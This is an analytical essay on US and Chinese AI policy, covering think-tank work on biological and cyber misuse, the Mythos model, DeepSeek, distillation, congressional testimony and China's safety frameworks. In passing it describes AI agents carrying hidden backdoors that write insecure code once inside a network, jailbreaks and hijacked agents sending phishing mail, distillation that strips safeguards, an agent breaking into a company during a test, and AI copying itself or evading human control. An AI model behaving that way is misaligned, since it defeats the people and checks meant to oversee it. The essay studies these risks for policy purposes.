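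Mehta's main argument was about trust. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent wanted speed above all. Mehta warned that if the government removed state protections before replacing them, people would become more suspicious and use AI less, while China was succeeding with its own push for adoption. He accepted the administration's aim of outcompeting China but argued that its method was bad.

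This may well have been the argument most likely to persuade that White House. Allen and Adamson made a similar argument for safety institutes in 2024, and it has the same weakness. Mehta listed model safety among the public's concerns, next to deepfakes, copyright and children's safety, but did not mention loss of control.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. The government began to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a process like the one for approving new medicines, but technology companies and others in the White House objected. Trump postponed a May 21 ceremony for signing an executive order and signed a weaker order on June 2.

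That order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. Officials identify these models through classified tests of hacking ability, not a compute threshold. According to its text, nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. The order reflects concern about misuse, specifically cyberattacks, and a wish not to slow American companies down.

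Testing hacking ability directly is more precise than counting operations, and it follows one of the suggestions from the CSET workshops. But the test requires an existing model, and a model that hacks poorly but deceives its operators would not qualify. The 30 days also come before release to partners, so they exclude the time when a developer uses the model only on its own computers.

Mehta and Lauryn Williams, a colleague who works on technology and security, objected to the order on other grounds in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026). They expected it to change little, since the largest developers had already agreed to government testing. They thought it gave the agencies that understood cybersecurity too little say in which models to cover, and the White House chief of staff too much. They also argued that the AI companies' enormous valuations depended on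 mass adoption, which public distrust could prevent. They again based their case for stronger rules on trust and competition, and the danger they discussed was cyberattacks.

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict access to Mythos and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The paper describes the result as an improvised licensing system. Officials had just disclaimed mandatory licensing, but export controls gave them another way to restrict a model, and they published no criteria that other developers could follow.

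Caroli and Mehta observed that Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back and that no authority could have compelled it to. Another company might have released the same model for commercial reasons. They predicted that the case for a legal duty to withhold dangerous models would grow stronger, and noted that New York had removed such a duty from the RAISE Act. They also wrote that governments need to monitor models after release, because approval beforehand covers a model at only one point in time. The arguments for a duty to withhold and for monitoring would also apply to a model that behaves badly on its own, although their example was a model that attackers could misuse.

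On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a possible successor to Biden's order that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Its section on frontier models follows the state laws on safety plans and disclosure, and adds independent organizations that verify companies' compliance, as Virginia and Connecticut had recently done. Caroli and Mehta welcomed the resemblance as evidence of an emerging consensus. If Congress passes the draft, its wording on loss of control will matter more than any one state's, because states could not go further during the override.

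Searches found no comment from either center on the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. Caroli and Mehta's objection to relying on Anthropic's restraint also applies to the accord, since a company faces no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

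## Research on biological and cyber misuse

Biden's and Trump's officials disagreed about most AI rules, but both wanted to test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. These subjects suited CSIS and CSET because they involve attackers that security analysts already study, such as terrorist groups and hostile states. Agencies also already regulate dangerous pathogens and defend government networks. Researchers can measure how much AI helps, for example by giving chatbots to half of a group of volunteers and comparing their results with the other half's.

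CSET has teams on biotechnology and cybersecurity. CSIS's AI center wrote about biological weapons. In the fall of 2025, a separate CSIS group on global health security began ranking the most urgent gaps in American biodefense, according to CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. That group considered natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so its case for better defenses did not depend on AI.

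### Batalis on the path to a biological attack

In *AI and Biorisk*, published in late 2023, CSET biotechnology researcher Steph Batalis started from the point that people can cause biological harm without AI. The paper compared what novices and trained scientists could do with two kinds of AI tool. Chatbots could find and explain information for novices, mostly about pathogens that already exist, but trained scientists had less need of that help. Scientists could gain more from biological design tools, which are AI models that predict or design molecules and other parts of living things. Novices were unlikely to use these tools successfully because the tools required knowledge of both science and programming.

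Batalis thought the barrier to scientific information was low, even for beginners. About 237,000 students took the Advanced Placement biology exam in 2022, and free online courses taught the same material. She was unsure how much a chatbot improved on an internet search, but noted that one might encourage people who had assumed they could not make biological weapons. She limited her assessment to the tools available in the fall of 2023.

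*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) traces the steps from an idea to an outbreak and lists the safeguards that could interrupt the process at each step.

| Step | Where AI comes in | Possible safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chatbots gather information, and design tools suggest changes to organisms | Limits on what models answer, tests before release, checks on users |
| Materials | AI could help suppliers recognize dangerous orders | Screening of DNA orders and customers |
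| Laboratory work | AI agents could run automated equipment, though so far more plausibly for chemistry than for biology | Customer checks and human review at laboratories for hire |
| Release | Any help from a chatbot belongs to planning | Intelligence and police work |
| Spread | AI could help health officials detect outbreaks and design treatments | Disease surveillance, diagnostic tests, vaccines |

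Most of these safeguards apply to people, goods and institutions, and only the first row deals mainly with AI models. Batalis supported safeguards on models, but her main argument was that officials should treat them as one layer among several, partly because the other layers also work against attackers who never use AI.

She acknowledged weaknesses in each layer. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous organism, but federal rules at the time only required researchers spending federal grants to buy from companies that screened, so an attacker could buy elsewhere. As of October 2024, no standard guidelines defined a biological risk for AI models, so developers had to decide for themselves what to test. Developers who release their models openly also cannot prevent users from retraining them on data the developers had left out. CSET later drew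 on this work in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, its response to a government request for advice.

### The CSIS report on bioterrorism

Adamson and Allen put more weight on AI itself in August 2025. In CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, they built on Allen's 2023 Senate testimony that biological weapons need fewer experts than they once did, and warned that AI could reduce that number further. They also warned that chatbots might soon make attacks much easier to plan, and that future design tools might produce pathogens worse than any in nature.

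Their evidence on chatbots came largely from AI companies. OpenAI had written in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In April, researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Anthropic had asked people to plan a biological attack on paper with help from its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, and treated a score of 80 percent as a sign of substantially greater risk. One employee scored 91 percent, but the average was below 80 percent.

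Adamson and Allen acknowledged that biological design tools could not yet create a pandemic pathogen, but thought the tools were improving fast and had few safeguards. Epoch AI had surveyed 370 biological AI models and found that fewer than 3 percent had any safeguards. DNA screening also depended heavily on a federal list of 63 regulated pathogens and toxins. In a December 2024 experiment, researchers found that some commercial screening software missed many AI-altered versions of known toxins. After they adjusted the software, it detected up to 97 percent of them.

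*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by experts from universities, AI companies and research organizations, described the existing studies as early, often speculative, and limited in their methods. It found no support in the literature for the claim that the chatbots of the time significantly increased biological risk. Adamson and Allen replied that the review relied on company tests from early 2024, and that the same companies had since reported greater danger. They also argued that security policy cannot deal only with attacks that have already happened, citing Pearl Harbor and September 11.

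This is a good reply, and it applies equally to loss of control. In 2024 Allen and Adamson advised safety institutes to move away from "doom and gloom". Ten months later they described an engineered flu that could make Covid-19 look like the common cold. They were therefore willing to plan for an uncertain catastrophe, as long as a person intended it. If they had applied the same standard to AI systems that resist correction, they would not have treated the lack of a real case in 2025 as a reason to wait.

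They recommended that Congress fund NIST and CAISI, because the Trump administration had given both more biosecurity work while proposing to cut NIST's budget by nearly 30 percent. Another of their three recommendations was that CAISI, with help from other agencies and foreign safety institutes, test the most powerful design tools, including those made by universities and nonprofits.

The third was a screening system that uses AI to predict what an ordered DNA sequence would do, even if the sequence matches nothing on a list. A supplier would ship low-risk orders at once and ask more questions about medium-risk ones. High-risk orders would need government approval or proof of the customer's credentials. If the system was, say, 80 percent confident that a sequence could cause a pandemic, the supplier would stop the order and alert the authorities.

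This proposal answers a question Batalis had left open about how harmful a predicted sequence must be, and how certain the prediction, to justify a warning. But it depends on AI models that predict biological effects better than those available in 2025. Batalis preferred to improve on imperfect lists while researchers worked on better methods, and officials could follow her advice immediately. The two approaches are compatible, and neither requires knowing how much chatbots help attackers.

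### What the laboratory trial found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

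The participants worked on five tasks that modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The AI group did better on some other measures. At keeping human cells alive, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

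The trial was too small to settle whether AI improved success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with AI. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone obtain them. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which advised on the design but did not control it.

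People gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices using AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices using only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

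These results support Batalis's separation of planning from physical work. They fit less well with her view that beginners could already get information easily, because adding a chatbot to internet search helped a great deal. The laboratory trial also gives a rough measure of her claim that novices can cause harm without AI. About one in fifteen completed the core tasks using only the internet, though the researchers had removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face.

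The results count more heavily against the CSIS report. The AI group could use o3 and Claude Opus 4 with the companies' safety filters switched off, and Adamson and Allen had cited warnings from the makers of both models. Although o3 had outscored 94 percent of virologists, novices in the AI group did not finish significantly more of the work. Adamson and Allen's warning that weapons of mass destruction might come within reach of "evil morons" was premature for chatbots in the summer of 2025.

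It may be less premature now. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer biology models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using AI. According to CSET, by 2026 leading companies were restricting access to their most capable models, such as GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, because of biological and cyber risks. These restrictions lose the companies potential customers, so their concern is probably sincere, but it does not show how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory. Officials could find out by funding a larger version of the trial with current models, which would cost little compared with most biodefense programs.

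### Lohn on attackers and defenders

In CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn asked whether AI would favor cyberattackers or defenders. He collected nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 about the general nature of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 likely effects.

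Lohn concluded that there was no single answer. His shorter account for policymakers, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), explained why attackers and defenders need different things from AI. Attackers depend on new ideas and can tolerate mistakes. Defenders have a huge number of routine jobs, such as installing updates and checking alerts, and a faulty update can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. AI companies win attention by showing that their models can do something new, which suits attackers. Lohn therefore wanted funders and test designers to reward models that do simple things reliably.

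Defenders also design the systems that attackers target. They can slow suspicious connections, lock an account after several wrong passwords, or require a person to approve the deletion of important files. They can run powerful AI models on large servers, while an attacker who moves too much data risks setting off an alarm. Lohn thought AI would probably strengthen defenses as long as it did not find new flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

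Another protection is defense in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between an attacker and a target. If three independent barriers each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But an attacker who tries a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure will do better. This is why cheap, intelligent attackers could be so important. Lohn examined the mathematics in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), and in May 2025 he still considered layered defenses promising against large numbers of such attackers.

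He had become more worried by December, after hackers used Anthropic's tools in a campaign run largely by AI. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an article in which he warned that defense in depth was breaking down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. In September, CNAS (2025) had described AI systems as only beginning to be able to carry out complex operations on their own, though it expected rapid progress.

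Lohn had thought attackers would benefit most if AI became good at finding new flaws. Less than a year after his brief, Mythos brought that scenario much closer. Anthropic's choice to limit early access followed the logic of Lohn's analysis, since it let some defenders make repairs before attackers had the same tool. For the longer term, he proposed research on software that engineers can prove to be secure and on ways to install updates without shutting systems down. CSIS's Mehta and Williams instead considered which agencies should choose the models for government testing.

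Secure software and faster updates became more urgent in 2026, because Mythos could find flaws in systems that their owners could not update quickly. Lohn's list of 44 effects was less useful to officials with limited budgets. He did not estimate which effects would be largest, so officials could not tell from the list whether spending on secure software would do more good than spending on faster updates.

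### The case for putting misuse first

A research center has good reasons to begin with misuse. The harm is already happening: cyberattacks have closed hospitals and a major fuel pipeline in the United States, and by the estimates Lohn cites, they cost trillions of dollars a year. Many of the remedies are also worthwhile whatever happens to AI, since disease surveillance detects natural outbreaks and better software protects against ordinary criminals.

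Researchers can also correct mistaken predictions about misuse by running trials. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the central tasks. Officials now know that both figures were far too high. Researchers can stage tests of whether a model misbehaves, but they cannot run a comparable trial of a full loss of control.

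Research on misuse also had a political advantage. Trump's AI Action Plan had a section on biosecurity, which Adamson and Allen could quote when they asked for more money for CAISI. The plan had only one line that a writer could quote to support funding for work on loss of control.

Some of this work also protects people against AI systems that act on their own. Once an engineer repairs a software flaw, neither a criminal nor a rogue AI agent can exploit it. A DNA supplier that checks the sequence itself can stop a dangerous order whether a person or an AI placed it. So even a center that knew nothing about misalignment could reduce the damage a misaligned system might do.

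### The assumption of a human attacker

Much of the work nevertheless assumes that a person is in charge of the AI. Batalis judged the danger of each tool by the user's expertise, the user's intentions and the novelty of the threat. She suggested that better methods of tracing an outbreak to its source would deter attackers who feared being caught. She also described customer checks that verify the buyer's identity, qualifications and valid need for the product. An AI agent has no reason to fear prison, and one working through a real scientist's account could pass all three checks.

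Lohn made the same assumption about cyber defense, expecting investigators to keep identifying attackers mainly through intercepted communications, ownership of the computers involved, and motive. That approach works poorly if no person chose the target, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

A rogue AI system would have to exploit software flaws or order DNA in largely the same way as a human attacker, so defenders can guard those routes regardless of motive. This approach works less well for an AI agent that an organization has deliberately installed and given permission to act, because the agent is already behind the barriers and defense in depth protects mainly against outsiders.

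Lohn recommended that people who buy and design critical systems keep a manual way of running them, and that operators keep the skill to use it, because people can adapt in a crisis, including one caused by a cyberattack or a digital failure. The threat of cyberattacks alone would justify this advice, so it does not show that CSET treated loss of control as a separate risk. But a power company that followed it could still run its plant after switching off an AI system that had stopped obeying instructions.

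He also wanted the owners of critical systems to rehearse emergencies in which AI suddenly finds many new flaws. At little cost, they could add a second exercise in which the attacker is the company's own AI agent and staff must work out who has the authority to shut it down.

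## Readings of DeepSeek and model distillation

Anthropic could limit who used Mythos because it kept the model on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up that control because it cannot recall downloaded copies. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and those of R1, which shows its reasoning before it answers, on January 20, 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

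Much of the shock came from a reported training cost of $5.576 million. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, Allen explained that DeepSeek had multiplied 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covered only V3's final, successful pretraining run and left out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later stages of training, and the cost of running the model for users. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Allen did not accuse DeepSeek of deception, since its paper had stated clearly what the figure covered.

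### Allen on chips and the American lead

Allen argued against two popular conclusions, that DeepSeek's success was propaganda and that it proved American export controls useless. Researchers outside China had reproduced some of DeepSeek's results. The first controls, from October 2022, restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia reduced the exchange speed and legally sold China the H800 chip, which DeepSeek said it had used. Officials knew of this gap by December 2022 but did not close it until October 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

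The report's larger concern was Huawei, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Government officials told CSIS that shell companies had obtained more than two million Huawei chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for a million of Huawei's best AI processors before losses in assembly. An American plan to restrict the memory chips Huawei needed also leaked four months before it took effect, which Allen compared to deciding on a surprise attack "without the surprise". Because of the leak, Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply.

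He concluded that the United States could not expect a lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive controls. He wanted the country to use that time to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, and then build more lasting advantages.

CSET's analysts largely agreed with him about chips. Toner told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that access to computing power was America's biggest advantage and that the controls, though badly enforced, showed signs of being a huge success. She also said officials neglected the machines that make chips. Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) described the money, semiconductors and models needed for advanced AI as areas of intense competition with China.

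Allen's report discusses open release only as a business strategy and a way to attract programmers to Huawei's software. It does not discuss whether DeepSeek tested its models for dangerous abilities, or what might follow from publishing the weights of a more capable model. *DeepSeek*, Allen's written testimony to a House science subcommittee that April, also leaves out model safety.

Allen judged DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which put DeepSeek about half a year behind. If that gap persisted, an ability that American companies kept behind safeguards could be free to download within months. The length of the lead also limits how long an American developer can hold back a model for safety work before a Chinese rival overtakes it. Allen predicted human-level AI and urged the United States to get there first, but did not ask how much of its lead it should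 use to make sure that people could control the result. He thanked Danzig for comments on drafts, but the report does not take up the distinction between superiority and security that Danzig draws in *Technology Roulette*.

Others at the April hearing did raise safety. According to Hendrix's transcript, Obernolte, who chaired it, cited an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at blocking information about biological weapons. Fist, by then at the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warned that an AI agent could contain a hidden back door. It might write good software until it was running inside an American organization's network, then start writing insecure code. He said nobody could yet detect such back doors, and he recommended interpretability research. That research would also help with loss of control, because finding either planted behavior or misalignment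 requires knowing what a model will do in untested conditions.

Jensen was the only CSIS witness in these hearings to describe testing DeepSeek's behavior. In May he told the House subcommittee that his laboratory checked whether models, including DeepSeek's and Google's, gave escalatory answers to foreign policy questions. He wanted voluntary associations to do more of this testing because he feared government overreach and self-serving claims by companies. His tests examined models' tendencies, which Allen's analysis left out, but his concern was that a model would give leaders reckless advice.

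### What the government tested

The Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the center published its results on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance, which is evidence against the popular belief that DeepSeek had made AI uniquely cheap.

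The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

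These tests covered a question that Allen had not raised, and the jailbreak result is a strong warning about misuse. But resistance to jailbreaks gives limited protection when a model's weights are published, because a determined user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In every security test that NIST describes, a person supplied the malicious request. None examined whether a DeepSeek model deceives its operators or evades correction on its own, so the published findings do not show whether Chinese and American models differ in these behaviors.

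Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI" and said American AI "dominates". The center had good reason to test a popular foreign product, as downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. But Lutnick's framing credits American developers for being safer than DeepSeek, which is a low standard, since a model that obeys 8 percent of malicious requests can still do harm.

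### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer writes many prompts, often on difficult skills such as programming, sends them to the teacher, and trains the student to give similar answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skill this way, and its developer doesn't have to pay experts to write the examples.

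Google researchers developed an early form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Companies now routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series, and academics distill commercial models for research. American companies object when competitors distill their models, and their terms of service forbid it.

Allen thought there was quite strong evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, because early versions of its model often identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked. A model could also learn that habit from ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, so this evidence is weaker than he suggested. Better evidence came in early 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek,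 Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Allen argued that if a frontier model is very expensive to develop but cheap to copy through distillation, AI companies are like drug companies without patents, and investors may stop funding research. He therefore expected lasting advantage to come from data centers, which are harder to copy than ideas.

Distillation also raises a safety problem, because a developer can copy a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A student may learn some of the teacher's refusals, since these are outputs too, but a developer who wants only the abilities can leave out questions the teacher would refuse or delete the refusals before training. Protections outside the teacher model, such as blocking suspicious accounts or screening answers with separate software, don't pass to the student. The student's developer can add its own safeguards. CAISI's jailbreak results are consistent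 with safeguards being lost in distillation, but they would look the same if DeepSeek had done little safety training.

### Toner's case to the House, May 2025

Toner testified twice on protecting American AI technology, first on May 7, 2025. According to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she faced a skeptical chairman, Representative Darrell Issa, who opened by warning that requiring companies to disclose trade secrets in the name of transparency would give foreign adversaries an advantage.

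In her prepared statement, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner named two critical national security interests, protecting the secrets of leading AI companies and "understanding and monitoring the technology being built" inside them. She told Issa's subcommittee that the two did not conflict because they mostly concerned different information. Thieves want the weights, training methods and data, while officials need to know what a model can do, what goals its developer trains it to pursue, and how the developer manages risk and uses AI internally. Where the information overlaps, a company could disclose it only to the government, or let independent auditors work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement.

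She recommended that the government and companies share more intelligence about threats, and that Congress press companies on their safety promises and cybersecurity and fund secure chips and data centers. She also proposed letting companies work together on "safety and security issues" without fear of antitrust law, and making it easier for them to vet staff.

When asked whether the need to beat China ruled out regulation, Toner said no. She argued that good rules need not slow companies down and could win over consumers who distrust AI products, and that people who make this argument overlook China's own substantial regulation. Allen and Adamson made a similar argument about trust in support of safety institutes. But Toner also wanted rules to protect citizens and democratic institutions, so her case did not depend on sales. When asked whether companies should have to join the government's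 testing and threat-sharing programs, she answered, "No, most likely not."

### Toner's case to the Senate, April 2026

By the time the Senate Judiciary Committee met on April 22, 2026, distillation had become the main complaint against Chinese AI companies. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accepted the strong evidence of it but doubted that it was the main reason for China's progress. Distillation provides training data, while stealing the weights provides the whole model, in a file of perhaps several terabytes. Theft takes other forms too. A hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about AI chips.

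Toner classed distillation as misuse, since a distiller uses the same commercial service as a fraudster or a hacker. Companies could therefore use the same monitoring against all of them, although stricter monitoring would also block some legitimate customers. She made seven recommendations. The assessments of them in the last column below are not hers.

| Recommendation | Toner's reason | Bearing on loss of control |
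|---|---|---|
| Expand voluntary cooperation between government and AI companies | Agencies know about adversaries and weapons, and companies see how people misuse models | Indirect: the same channels could carry reports of models misbehaving |
| Clarify antitrust rules on joint defense | Company lawyers limit the sharing of information about threats | Slight, because the proposal covers theft and misuse |
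| Remove legal barriers to vetting and monitoring staff | Insiders can take secrets | None, and monitoring might discourage whistleblowers |
| Avoid measures that target distillation at the expense of other priorities | They could hurt American companies or divert effort from worse threats | None |
| Use the FBI and intelligence agencies to investigate Chinese efforts | Officials do not know whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns | None |
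| Push companies to improve cybersecurity | The country cannot lead if adversaries have its best technology | Indirect: barriers that stop a thief copying a model may also stop the model copying itself |
| Protect whistleblowers and promote transparency about the most advanced systems | Employees can raise concerns that existing laws do not cover | Direct |

Someone who cared only about staying ahead of China could support the first six. The antitrust proposal also became narrower. In 2025 Toner wanted to protect cooperation on safety as well as security, which could have covered companies sharing findings about models that resist shutdown. The 2026 version covers distillation, other security threats and misuse.

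The seventh recommendation is different because competition alone gives companies a reason to withhold such information. Toner wrote that intellectual property concerns "must not be used as an excuse not to share information" about risks, including AI "potentially evading human control entirely". She wanted companies to disclose how much they used their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate AI research, because many researchers feared a runaway cycle of ever more capable systems. She wrote that openness would keep this from "transpiring in secret". Neither export controls nor customer screening would reveal such a cycle, so concern about misuse alone would not justify this recommendation.

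She limited her case for transparency by opposing any requirement that companies disclose information that would damage their competitiveness. This exception could let them withhold the training details an investigator needs to explain why a model deceives people. She also put most of her reasoning on transparency under the heading "An Aside", where a senator interested in Chinese theft might skip it. She did not argue that distilled copies may lose their safeguards, an argument that would have tied the hearing's subject directly to safety.

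She was blunter when Senator Josh Hawley questioned her, saying that "right now, the winner of any AI race between the U.S ...", according to CSET. She thought it very important for American companies to stay ahead, but not "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet". She told Senator Dick Durbin that the gap between the technology's strategic importance and the government's small part in developing it was unprecedented, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026).

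In her testimony, Toner used the language of competition to argue for safety. In his account of DeepSeek, Allen warned that America might lose its lead. Toner agreed about the lead but said that the winning country could still lose to its own technology. Arguing one point did not persuade senators of the other, since a committee could adopt her advice on theft and ignore the rest.

Congress and the White House acted first on model theft. On the day she testified, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require assessments of distillation campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The White House issued a memorandum on the same subject the next day. Sanctions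 might deter some distillers, but they would not give officials any information about the models inside American companies.

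## Analysis of Chinese safety positions and the US–China AI dialogue

Toner told the Senate that the winner of an AI race between the United States and China would be the AI. If she was right, both governments have equal reason to worry about losing control of AI, and they could work on the problem together while competing over chips and models. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and Chinese experts have since written about the risk in more detail. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reopened official talks on AI.

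### The Chinese framework of 2024

The main Chinese document on AI risk comes from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks and matches each one to technical measures. The last is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The committee warned that AI systems might acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

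This description of loss of control is more specific than those Allen and Murdick gave the Senate a year earlier, but it should not include self-awareness. An AI system could copy itself or evade its operators without being aware of anything, and a reader who thinks the danger requires self-awareness may conclude it is very far away.

The committee's technical remedy is much weaker than its warning. It recommended efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These would help if an AI managing a power grid stopped obeying instructions, but the recommendation does not cover a model that a developer is still training or keeps for internal use.

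Other parts of the framework are more useful, although TC260 did not present them as answers to this risk. It advised organizations in key sectors to keep AI under human control and to be able to "swiftly shift to human-based or traditional methods" after an accident. Lohn of CSET gave American operators nearly the same advice about cyberattacks. TC260 also wanted developers to be able to restore earlier versions of commercial products, and wanted the authorities to register AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Biden's executive order imposed a similar reporting duty at the time, but Trump ended it four months later. If American negotiators now asked China to register its largest models, they would be asking for something US federal law does not require.

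Much of TC260's framework covers other matters, including threats to "ideological security", the use of AI for "cognitive warfare", and the danger that "certain countries" would use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software. Allen, by contrast, regards American export controls as necessary to preserve the US lead. Officials from the two countries could therefore agree that AI safety is important while wanting opposite policies on chips.

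### The revision of 2025

The CAC guided work on a second version, which came out on September 15, 2025. China's computer emergency response center organized the drafting, with help from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the new version added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first principle is that people should keep the final authority to make decisions, whereas the earlier version had put human control at the end of a list of risks. The drafters also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

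Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025), because the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, said the revision had brought existential risks into policy.

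Other commentary exaggerates how much was new. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a declaration and the second as an instruction manual. Two of its examples of the upgrade, the ability to return to earlier versions of a model and cooperation through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, were already in the 2024 text. The more important changes for loss of control were the new principle and the shutdown mechanisms.

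Those mechanisms have a serious gap, since a one-click stop cannot reach downloaded copies of open models such as DeepSeek's, and the Chinese government has generally supported open release. The drafters warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but their only technical remedy was better assessment of flaws that spread from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer found that remedy unsatisfying.

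The phrase "loss of control" can also mislead readers of these documents. In 2024 TC260 used it for failures that improper use or an outside attack might cause in systems such as energy and transport. In 2025 the drafters warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a misuse risk. An analyst who counted uses of the phrase would overestimate how much the two governments agree about AI that escapes human direction.

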